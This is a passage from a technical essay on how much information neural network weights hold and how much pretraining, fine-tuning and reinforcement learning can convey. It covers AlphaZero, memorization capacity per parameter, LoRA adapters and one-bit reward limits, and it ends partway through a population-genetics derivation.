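AlphaZero is a game-playing program from the company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how it started from random weights and learned chess only from games against itself. After four hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program.

Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in the chess network's weights came from. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, but the network has tens of millions of parameters. By the rerun argument, the rules, the program and the random seeds are enough to reproduce the weights exactly, so the weights' Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Shannon's theory doesn't explain the information either, because no data came from outside. Yet someone who has the weights can play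 far better than someone who has only the rules.

They answer that the classical measures assume unlimited computation. An observer with unlimited time would have no use for the weights, because it could rerun the training or use the even shorter minimax program, which plays perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. But rerunning the training takes thousands of hours on specialized chips, and no computer could finish the minimax search. The best program for a player who has to move within minutes is much longer. Computation alone can create information for such a player, in the sense that the weights hold the results of computation the player has no time to do.

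Finzi and colleagues observed a small version of this effect. They used a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a simple rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained neural networks to predict the row after 64 steps. When the computation budget was small, the best networks predicted the final row directly. Their epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because they learned more of the moving patterns that the rule produces. Above a certain budget, networks that wrote out intermediate rows did better, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because these networks had learned the short rule itself.

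A defender of Kolmogorov complexity could accept all of this and still deny that AlphaZero created any information. On this view, its weights are simple but take a long time to compute. *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* (Bennett, 2018) presents logical depth as a measure of complexity. An object's logical depth is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce it, so AlphaZero's weights would have great depth despite containing few bits. The defender could also add a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity. If the limit is shorter than the training run, the short program that trains AlphaZero no longer qualifies, and the complexity of the weights may be large.

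The defender could also object that epiplexity depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a risk model that learns about market crises from a simulator. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data can fall sharply.

These replies are enough to resolve the AlphaZero puzzle, because any measure that accounts for computing time can distinguish the rules from the trained player. Plain Kolmogorov complexity cannot, because a program that trains AlphaZero for one game differs by only a few digits from one that trains it for ten million, so the two resulting players have almost the same complexity.

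Epiplexity has a clearer advantage when structure and noise are mixed. A short, fast program can produce the output of a random number generator, so the output's Kolmogorov complexity is small even with a time limit, although nobody can predict it without the seed. Classical theory also has a measure of structure alone, called sophistication, but Finzi and colleagues prove that adding a time limit in the obvious way makes sophistication nearly the same small constant for every string.

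Finzi and colleagues mention megabytes but did not measure how many bits AlphaZero's weights contain, and the number of parameters doesn't determine it. But the puzzle shows that a count of bits depends on how much computation the receiver can do, as well as on what the receiver already knows. The same is true of a language model, except that a receiver who wants to rerun its training also needs the training text.

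### Accumulated and retained information

The requential code includes information the student later forgot, as did the count of labels that overwrote one another in a single weight. Suppose the coin in the first example keeps switching between 90 percent heads and 90 percent tails, and the student needs 50 bits of messages to adapt each time. After 100 switches, the messages total 5,000 bits, but the student retains only the few bits that describe its current probability.

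Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their code never gets shorter during training, and they do not know whether forgotten information could be removed from it. Some of the accumulated bits are clearly unnecessary, because their improvements to the teacher produced a shorter code without making the student worse. The total is still an upper limit on what the final student retains, but the gap can widen as training continues. The limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured applies only to what a network retains.

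At 1 bit per parameter, a student the size of the example model would take 70 billion bits to encode, or 0.05 bits for each of its 1.4 trillion training tokens. This figure is extrapolated from models at most one-seventieth as large, and it applies to a student trained by this method, not to Chinchilla itself. The true code length may be considerably lower, because the number of bits per parameter fell as models grew. The example model's regret of 88 billion bits also suggests a lower figure, since regret in the experiments of Finzi and colleagues was typically several times the length of the requential code.

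## Filling networks with random data to find their capacity

Researchers can find a network's capacity, the most information that training can make it store, by training it on more random data than it can hold and counting the bits it retains. Random data works best because nothing learned from one random sequence helps to predict another, whereas a model that predicts an English sentence well may have memorized the sentence or may only have learned English.

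Suppose each token is picked at random from a list of 2,048, with equal odds and regardless of the tokens before it. Each token then takes 11 bits to encode, so a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704 bits. A model that has never seen the sequence cannot encode it in fewer bits on average. If a trained model's predictions encode it in 100 bits, training must have written the other 604 bits into the weights.

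### Capacity for random tokens

Morris and colleagues used such sequences to measure what they call unintended memorization. This is the information a model holds about its particular training examples, beyond what it could know about such data in general. A reference model represents the general knowledge. For an example x, the number of memorized bits is

$$m(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

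which is what a receiver with the reference model saves by getting the trained model as well. The receiver uses whichever model predicts x better, so the saving is never negative. One of their examples is a training text that gives the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. A trained model may reproduce the digits, but they don't count as memorized if the reference model can work them out. For random tokens, the reference is simply even odds on every token.

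The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each training run lasted a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. Models that were large enough memorized the small data sets completely. As the data sets grew, the number of bits a model memorized levelled off at a maximum, which is its capacity. Capacity rose in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, although the figure ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 for networks of different depths and widths.

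As a check, Morris and colleagues kept the number of sequences at 4,096 and varied their length. They predicted that a model would memorize all the bits in the data, up to the model's capacity. The predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percent.

These models used 16-bit numbers. Training with 32-bit numbers doubled the size of the file but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Even at 16 bits, the data filled less than a quarter of the file. A better training method might store more, so the measurements are lower limits on capacity. In one test, the total information stored from each of the two largest data sets was still well below the plateau after a million training steps, probably because each sequence had come up too few times.

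### Real text after the capacity fills

Morris and colleagues then replaced the random tokens with short passages of web text, after removing duplicates. The reference was now a model trained on much more text. As the training set grew, unintended memorization rose until it approached the model's capacity, then fell. Loss on unseen text rose as the information in the training set approached that capacity, and fell rapidly once the training set exceeded it.

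Their explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, and so learns general patterns. More text also provides more evidence of those patterns, which would help even a model with room for every passage. But the turning point came later for larger models, as we would expect if limited capacity were the cause.

The measure of unintended memorization leaves out anything the reference model has also learned, so it falls when a model replaces memorized passages with general patterns, even if the weights hold as much information as before. A model with 20 million parameters, trained past its capacity, still memorized some passages, mostly ones with rare words. Of the 20 it memorized most, 17 contained text in languages other than English, and it could reproduce one Japanese passage when given only the first token.

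### Two bits of fact per parameter

A model that answers questions needs to store facts rather than exact sequences. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this kind of storage with invented people. Each person has a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The attributes other than the name contain 47.6 bits per person, including 16 for the birth date. With 100,000 people drawn from 160 million possible names, each name adds log₂ 1,600 = 10.6 bits. The whole collection holds about 5.8 million bits.

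The models trained on short biographies containing these facts, with the sentences changed at each exposure. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the loss on the names and attributes alone, ignoring phrases such as "was born on", and subtracted it from the loss expected of a model with no information about the people. Across models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, the peak was at least 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

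The limit depended little on the network's design. It held even without the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately and where researchers often think transformers store facts. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with models that run each token through the same layers four times. These models also stored about 2 bits per parameter, although they were better at tasks that combine several facts.

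Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not noticeably reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model filled with facts is therefore harder to compress than the language models that still performed well at 4 bits or fewer. However, Allen-Zhu and Li used only one rounding method, and they suggest that a model might do better if training took the rounding into account.

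Training on irrelevant text can also reduce the number of useful facts a model stores, even when the model retains little of that text. In one experiment, seven eighths of the tokens described people from a separate pool of 100 million, so most of those people appeared at most once. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the irrelevant text reduced the number of useful facts stored by a factor of 20. When a special token marked the useful biographies, the factor was only 2, apparently because the model learned which text to memorize.

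### Why facts give a lower figure

Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter counts only facts, not anything else the model memorized. In one variant, each person's biography kept the same wording throughout training. Every sentence came from one of 50 templates, and the six sentences could appear in any order, so the wording added about 43 bits per person. The capacity for facts was only slightly lower than before. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that these models also memorized sentence structures. Nobody measured how much of the wording the models memorized, but if they memorized all of it, their total storage was around 3.5 bits per parameter, close to the figure for random tokens.

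Repetition may also matter. The largest transformer in Morris and colleagues' precision comparison has 6.9 million parameters and can hold about 36,000 random sequences. In a million training steps on that many sequences, each would appear more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for each invented person.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned their training settings too little. They used random facts in the form of (Paris, capital of, France) and looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact without error. The width d is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. Each fact could appear up to 40,000 times, and an automated search chose the training settings. For data sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the smallest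 width that worked was close to

$$d = 2.756\,\ln(N+80.6)-10.09,$$

where N is the number of facts. The number of facts a network can memorize thus grows exponentially with its width, and 49,920 facts need a width of only about 19.

The formula covers only the width, so it need not contradict a fixed number of bits per parameter. The model also has a table with d numbers for each person, place or relation. With three relations in the data, the table gains a row for every three facts. For the largest data set, the table contains 99 percent of the parameters. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest data sets, with signs of levelling off.

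They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the size of the table. The smallest width was 6 with 9,216 entities and one relation, and 45 with 96 entities and 96 relations. By their parameter formulas, the two networks store about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, so moving most of the parameters from the table into the layers changed the ratio only modestly.

With better tuning and up to 40 times as many exposures, the capacity for facts stayed close to 2 bits per parameter, so short training is less likely to explain the gap between facts and random tokens. But these networks were tiny and had to recall every fact, while Morris and colleagues also counted partly memorized sequences.

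Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can memorize N facts with roughly √N parameters. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a million yes-or-no facts would take about a thousand parameters, each holding about a thousand bits. Real networks use far less precise weights, so the proof is not evidence that ordinary training could store more than a few bits in a 16-bit weight.

### The capacity of adapters

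Developers often fine-tune a model by freezing its weights and training a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin tables to a large table of frozen weights. For a 192-by-192 table, a rank-1 adapter trains 192 + 192 = 384 numbers instead of 36,864. Raising the rank widens the two thin tables, which adds trainable numbers.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, ran the same test on adapters with 704-bit random sequences. The base model had 2.2 million parameters and was pretrained on Wikipedia text. They added adapters of nearly equal size to either its MLP layers or its attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

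| What training could change | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |

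The result for the whole model agrees well with the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found for 32-bit training. Adapters stored less, between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. At nearly the same size, the adapter on the MLP layers stored about 1.5 times as much as the one on the attention layers. On a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters, it stored more than four times as much. Tan and colleagues point out that an MLP adapter changes the processing at each position directly, while an attention adapter acts partly through averages over earlier positions.

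All of these figures are lower limits, because they were still rising when training stopped. The last doubling of training time added 2 to 7 percent. The adapters ranked in the same order at every stage, so the comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute values.

The frozen model can also limit how much an adapter stores. On an untrained model with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The model's outputs are so small that no token can get a probability above about 2 percent, so the adapter can store at most about half of each token's 11 bits. When Tan and colleagues let training adjust one extra number that scales all the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than on the model trained on Wikipedia. The adapter apparently did not need features from earlier training to store random data.

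### Estimating a model's size from its knowledge

Many companies do not disclose how many parameters their models have. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates the number from how well a model answers questions about obscure facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, on subjects such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. On 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Li uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

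The estimates have a 90 percent range that extends about 3.2-fold in either direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the models of known size have more than a trillion parameters, so the true uncertainty is larger at that scale. Refusals lower a model's score and so its estimated size. The estimate was about 1.3 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and does not conclude that the model shrank.

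Li presents the method as a consequence of limited capacity, since a model needs enough parameters to hold the facts it knows. But if each answer takes about 9 bits, Li's figure for a founding year, all 1,400 answers would fit into about 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The estimate depends instead on the assumption that closed models learn rare facts about as well as open models of the same size. A developer could raise a model's score without adding parameters by training it on more text about obscure institutions.

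In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights. In their experiments with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a model could store nearly as much as an ordinary one with the same total number of parameters, even when it used only 9 percent of them for each token. Li's tests of mixture-of-experts models support this finding. The total number of parameters predicted those models' factual knowledge better than the number used for each token.

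### Capacity and content

At 2 bits per parameter, the example model could hold 140 billion bits of facts, or 17.5 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 252 billion bits of random tokens, or 31.5 gigabytes. Divided by the model's 1.4 trillion training tokens, these capacities are 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token. Both are large extrapolations, because the models filled with facts had at most 500 million parameters and those filled with random tokens had at most 20 million.

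Neither number measures how much information ordinary training put into the weights. A network's capacity is the same before and after training, as is the size of a 4-bit file of its weights. The amount of information training stores depends on what can be learned from the data and how often each item recurs.

The 1.4 trillion tokens used to train the example model contain about 3.7 trillion bits of detail that even an ideal model could not predict, based on the corrected scaling law's entropy of 1.82 nats per token. That is about 15 times the model's capacity for random tokens. Most of these details would also appear only once in training, whereas the facts about invented people had to be repeated hundreds of times to fill a network. Morris and colleagues estimate that when training uses 100 or more tokens per parameter, the loss on an average passage can no longer be used to tell whether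 it was in the training text.

Fine-tuning can leave almost all of an adapter's capacity unused. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems, using the correct answers as targets. At 2 bits per parameter, it had room for 4.4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems, not counting anything else it learned about addition. The same kind of adapter stored most of the bits in random secrets planted in another data set, so it could store arbitrary details when the task required them.

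Random data contains no grammar, arithmetic or other general patterns, so filling a network with it cannot measure how many bits a model uses for them. The requential code includes those bits. If its extrapolated length of 70 billion bits is right for a network the size of the example model, everything such a network learned would fit into half of its capacity for facts.

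## What each token or reward can convey

Training cannot give a network's weights more information about the world than the training data contain. For ordinary text, this limit is far above what a model can store. It is much lower when the only feedback on a long problem is whether the model got it right or wrong.

### A long gradient from a short message

The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. In the example model, the gradient has 70 billion entries, so at 16 bits each a single token produces 1.12 trillion bits, almost none of which is information about the text.

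Suppose four tokens could follow a passage, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Anyone who has the current weights and the passage can compute all four possible gradients before seeing the next token. The token only determines which of the four applies, so it conveys 1.75 bits on average, which is its entropy. The rest of the gradient comes from the training rule.

The general result is the data processing inequality: no calculation on a message can make it reveal more about its source. Let S be the facts about the world on which a text depends, X the text and W the trained weights. If the random seed and the training recipe do not depend on S, then

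$$I(S;W)\le I(S;X)\le H(X).$$

A second pass over the same text can store more of it in the weights, but it doesn't raise either limit. The inequality applies to transmitted information in Shannon's sense, but computation can still make information usable for someone with limited time, as AlphaZero's training did.

### The ceiling for the example model

Nobody knows the entropy of the training text, but an upper limit on it is the length of a prequential code, which equals the total loss over a single pass through the text. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, uses the same total as an upper limit on the bits needed to memorize a data set. For the example model, the corrected scaling law gives a total loss of about 4.1 trillion bits, or 2.9 bits per token.

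| Part of the total | Bits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detail that no model could predict | 3.68 trillion | 90% |
| Patterns the model still misses when training ends | 0.31 trillion | 8% |
| Regret, the extra loss before the model reached its final level | 0.09 trillion | 2% |

The largest part covers choices such as which of two synonyms a writer picked, or the digits of an order number. A model that memorized them would store real information about its training text, but they would not help it predict anything new. The split is approximate, because the scaling law's estimate of this part is extrapolated from models of limited size, and a different kind of model might find patterns in it that these models miss.

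The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar method to count the bits each token supplies in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A token conveys about 16 bits to a model that knows nothing about language, and about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. For most of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text, a token conveys about 3 bits.

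Ord checks this against GPT-4, with roughly a trillion parameters of about 30 bits each and 10 trillion training tokens. That also comes to 3 bits per token, and he takes the sizes of leading models as a sign that they learn much of the information in their training text. But a model can hold much less information than its file size suggests. At the 3.6 bits per parameter found with random tokens, such a model would have room for only 0.36 bits per training token.

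### One verdict per episode

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. Each answer the model writes is one episode, and a checking program gives it a reward, often 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, make the tokens of successful answers more likely and those of failed answers less likely.

Thinking Machines Lab derives a limit for these methods from the data processing inequality. For an answer τ, the update to the weights is

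$$G=A\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau),$$

where the advantage A is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that question. The model produced τ from its own weights and some random numbers, so the long vector on the right contains nothing new about how the checker marks answers. Only the single number A depends on the checker. If R is the unknown marking rule, and we treat everything before the episode as known, then

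$$I(G;R)\le H(A).$$

With a fixed baseline and a binary reward, H(A) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads as often as the model succeeds. For a success rate p, that is

$$h(p)=p\log_2\frac1p+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}.$$

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

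At a success rate of 0.1 percent, each success is very informative but so rare that the model needs an average of nearly 90 episodes to receive one bit. A model that never succeeds receives no information from the reward.

GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Binary rewards for eight answers convey at most 8h(p) bits, where h(p) is the binary entropy of the success rate p. If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't change the weights. This happens in 99.2 percent of groups of eight when the success rate is 0.1 percent.

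Supervised training conveys more than RL because it supplies the right answer, not just whether a guess was right. If a token is equally likely to be any of 32,000, seeing it conveys 15 bits, whereas learning whether one guess was right conveys about 0.0005. The model would need about 96,000 guesses to have a 95 percent chance of hitting the right token at least once. With only two equally likely answers, the difference disappears, since ruling out one reveals the other. RL on language therefore depends on pretraining to raise the success rate enough for rewards to be informative. Trainers can then make rewards more informative by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time.

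Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written answers token by token, lies between these cases. Thinking Machines Lab puts the usual loss on language-model data sets at around 1 bit per token. The ceilings below use that figure and Ord's.

| Training | Ceiling | Ceiling per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, for most of its length | about 3 bits per token | 3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a 1,000-token answer | about 1,000 bits | 1 |
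| RL with a binary reward, 10,000-token episode | 1 bit | 0.0001 |
| RL with a binary reward, million-token episode | 1 bit | 0.000001 |

The episode lengths are Ord's rough estimates for leading models in 2025. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem, depending on the version. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a model outputs a million tokens. Based on these figures, RL supplies tens of thousands to millions of times less information per token than pretraining.

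Those ratios compare ceilings, and pretraining falls far short of its own. The requential estimate for a student the size of the example model was 0.05 bits per token. At that rate, pretraining would lead by a factor of about 500 instead of 30,000 if a 10,000-token episode delivered its full bit. Most episodes also deliver less than a full bit, so the true ratio could be above or below 30,000. Ord warns that a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee more learning. He guesses that RL gives models great depth in the tasks they practise, at the expense of the breadth that pretraining gave them.

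### Small adapters are enough for reinforcement learning

If RL conveys so few bits, a small adapter should be able to store them all. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which supplies at most about 320,000 bits. Training a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest kind, with 3 million parameters, reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion weights, within the noise of RL. In supervised fine-tuning, small adapters fell behind larger ones after a number of steps that depended on their rank, apparently because they had reached their capacity.

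DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RL alone, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That makes 5.3 million episodes, and at most one bit from each gives a limit of 5.3 million bits. The example model's regret from pretraining is over 16,000 times that limit.

The experiment is consistent with the limit but is a weak test of it. A rank-1 adapter can hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, so it would have sufficed even if RL had conveyed ten times more information than the theory allows.

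### Reasoning gains from 26 bytes

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest adapter that still works. (Morris also led the random-token measurements of capacity.) Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a table of frozen weights W to

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top.$$

The tables U, Σ and V come from the most important directions of W, and the tables Pᵢ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the u numbers vᵢ, which every layer can share, so the adapter can shrink to a single number. This method is a version of the random-subspace training that Li and colleagues used on digit classifiers.

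RL brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training only 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83 percent. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95 percent and supervised fine-tuning reached 84 percent. Anyone who has the original model and the recipe can reproduce the change from the 13-number run with its 208 bits. The training run had about 90,000 episodes (7,500 problems, four answers each, three passes), so the weights stored at most 208 bits of the roughly 90,000 that the rewards could have supplied.

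The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports two scores for the untrained model on GSM8K. The figure is 76 percent in the text but 88.2 percent in the results table, which lists 76 as the score of a model with 3 billion parameters. If the higher figure is right, training the 13 numbers added about three points, and supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. The evidence from harder problems is better. Across six tests, the average score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent when RL trained 13 numbers and to 55.2 percent when it trained all the weights. Training 208 bits therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights, although the scores for the untrained and fully trained models came from another team's evaluation.

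Morris and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to the kind of information it supplies. A written solution includes many details of style and wording that don't affect whether it is correct, and in supervised fine-tuning the model has to learn them all. In RL, the features that make an answer succeed correlate with the reward, while irrelevant ones average out over many samples. The advantage may also arise because the written solutions differed from the model's own way of writing, a difference that supervised fine-tuning had to overcome. They note that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

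The result also depends on the starting model. Llama models hardly improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and Qwen models typically needed about a tenth as many as Llama for the same score. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones. All the tests were mathematical. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives generalization bounds from the fact that these tiny updates can be encoded in few bits.

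RL on image generators shows a similar pattern. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) froze an image model and trained only steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers added to the network's internal values. With two different rewards, RL on the vectors gained slightly more than ordinary RL. Steering vectors did not match supervised fine-tuning.

### Secrets in the training data

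Small updates show how little RL needs to store, but RL might store more in a large adapter. Tan and colleagues measured what supervised fine-tuning and GRPO each write when the adapter has spare capacity. They trained the same 2.2-million-parameter adapter on a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model, once with each method. Each run made three passes over the same 2,000 prompts, and GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt.

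On three-digit addition, GRPO and supervised fine-tuning both raised the model's accuracy from 77 percent to about 94 percent. The researchers counted how many more bits each adapter saved on its training answers than on comparable new ones. To correct for any difference in difficulty, they subtracted the same quantity for adapters trained on other sums. The GRPO adapter had stored about 57 bits specific to its examples, while the supervised fine-tuning adapter had stored 193.

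A second task asked for a field, such as an ID number, from a personnel record in the prompt, so the model only had to read. The researchers mixed in questions whose answers appeared only in the training targets. These secret answers were either random two-digit codes, worth 6.6 bits each, or eight-digit numbers, worth 26.4 bits each. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60 percent of those in the eight-digit numbers, while GRPO stored none.

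The model never guessed an eight-digit secret, so GRPO never rewarded one. It sometimes guessed the two-digit codes. For a code that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model wrote 1,536 answers, of which at most 10 were right. The loss on a code fell further with more correct guesses, but even ten correct guesses lowered it by only about half a bit, which was not enough to make the code more likely than it would be under uniform guessing.

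We can compare this with the theoretical limit. The untrained model gave the right code a probability of about 1 in 550, so each answer could convey about 0.02 bits. A code that appeared four times got 96 answers, which could convey at most about 2 bits. Supervised fine-tuning stored 5.4 bits of such codes, so the limit alone is enough to put GRPO behind. For the codes that appeared 64 times, the limit is about 30 bits, far more than the 6.6 bits needed. GRPO still failed on those codes, which shows that it can fall well short of the limit. An ideal learner could have done better by remembering which answers had failed.

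Addition turned out differently because the model already produced most of the right answers. GRPO sampled and rewarded each of them many times, reinforcing the complete answer each time. According to Tan and colleagues, the limit restricts what GRPO can learn about answers the model does not produce. Their comparison covers one small model and two artificial tasks, and GRPO could store more on a task where the model often guesses the secret.

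### How much a few bits can change

Models can improve sharply within a hundred steps of RL even if each episode conveys at most one bit, because that limit applies to information, not performance. If a model already has two ways of answering, one bit indicating which to use can double its test score.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) report in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that Olmo-3-7B, a pretrained model, solved 42 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems. When they forced every answer to begin with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", it solved 78 percent, with no change to its weights. A version trained with RL solved 75 percent. The researchers chose the opening from 20 candidates, and specifying that choice takes 4.3 bits. They picked the one that made the model's answers to 30 problems agree most often, so they didn't need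 to know the correct answers.

RL made the effective openings more likely. The predictions of the original and RL-trained models differed most at the first two tokens and were close after that. When the original model continued an opening written by the RL-trained model, it was about as accurate as that model.

The ability that the cue triggered had come from earlier training on text. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a training set of 10 billion tokens and repeated that stage of training. When answers had to begin with "Chicken", the model trained on the edited text solved 37.2 percent of the problems, while one trained on the original text solved 2.4 percent. These experiments used two main models and RL runs of a few hundred steps, so they do not show that long RL runs only select among existing habits.

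Training can improve a model even when the rewards convey nothing about which answers are correct. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) assigned rewards by coin toss and proved that such rewards have zero mutual information with the correctness of the answers. Yet one snapshot of a 7-billion-parameter model, which started at 13.5 percent accuracy on arithmetic problems, improved by an average of 26.8 percentage points over eight runs. Four of the runs reached between 59 and 77.5 percent. Picking the best of the eight would use at most 3 bits of information about correctness, the base-2 logarithm of 8.

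The effect varied widely across twelve snapshots from the same stage of training, from an average loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. On a snapshot from the end of the previous stage, random rewards added 4.3 points and correct ones added 79.5. The effect also depended on the prompt. When the questions were made of random tokens, some runs still improved greatly if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but none did without it. Prompts therefore add information that a count of reward bits leaves out.

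One reward can also change a model's behaviour far more than you would expect from one bit, because it reinforces the whole answer, and an answer of 10,000 tokens can contain a complete method. The reward still supplies at most one bit of new information, because the method came from the model's own weights and the random numbers used to sample the answer.

These findings are consistent with the limit for a binary reward, but they show that a method that conveys few bits can produce large improvements. The limit matters more for knowledge the model lacks, such as the planted secrets or a language it has never seen, because a few bits can select a behaviour only if the model already comes close to producing it.

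Richer feedback can convey more than one bit per episode. A score with eleven levels can convey up to 3.5 bits. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a teacher model grades every token of the student's answer, so the feedback grows with the length of the answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses written feedback, such as error messages from a program, and argues that the bottleneck is the single outcome reward, not RL itself. An agent that reads web pages or runs programs during an episode also takes in outside text, which breaks the assumption that only the reward comes from outside the model. Thinking Machines Lab concedes that the one-bit limit may hold only for policy-gradient methods, since an algorithm that learns to predict its environment could extract much more.

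But the extra bits help only if they are relevant to success. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies scores for each token that measure how the model's prediction changes when it sees a reference solution or a critique. Seeing either one can make a token more likely even if that token doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. When the scores did not track success, training on them could do substantially worse than training on one reward per answer.

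## How fast selection can add information, in theory

In natural selection, as in reinforcement learning, the feedback is only an outcome: whether an organism leaves offspring doesn't show which parts of its genome made the difference. AI researchers have asked how many bits one episode can add to a model. Biologists have asked the same about one generation of births and deaths in a species, and their answers range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits.

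A gene often exists in several versions, called alleles. An allele's frequency is its share of all copies of the gene in the population, and it reaches fixation when its frequency is 100 percent. An organism's fitness is its expected number of offspring, usually relative to the average. The examples below assume that each organism has one copy of each gene, although most animals have two.

### The cost of replacing an allele

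*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) defines the genetic information in an outcome as the negative logarithm of its probability of occurring by chance. Without selection, every copy of a gene is equally likely to be the one whose descendants eventually take over the population, so an allele with frequency p has probability p of reaching fixation. If selection makes its fixation certain, selection adds log₂(1/p) bits.

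The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had studied the same process by counting deaths. Suppose the old allele causes a fraction s of its carriers to die in each generation, and the new allele has frequency x. The deaths amount to s(1 − x) of the population, and x rises by about s·x(1 − x). Dividing the first by the second gives the deaths for each unit of increase in x, and adding these up from the starting frequency p gives

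$$\int_p^1 \frac{s(1-x)}{s\,x(1-x)}\,dx=\ln\frac1p.$$

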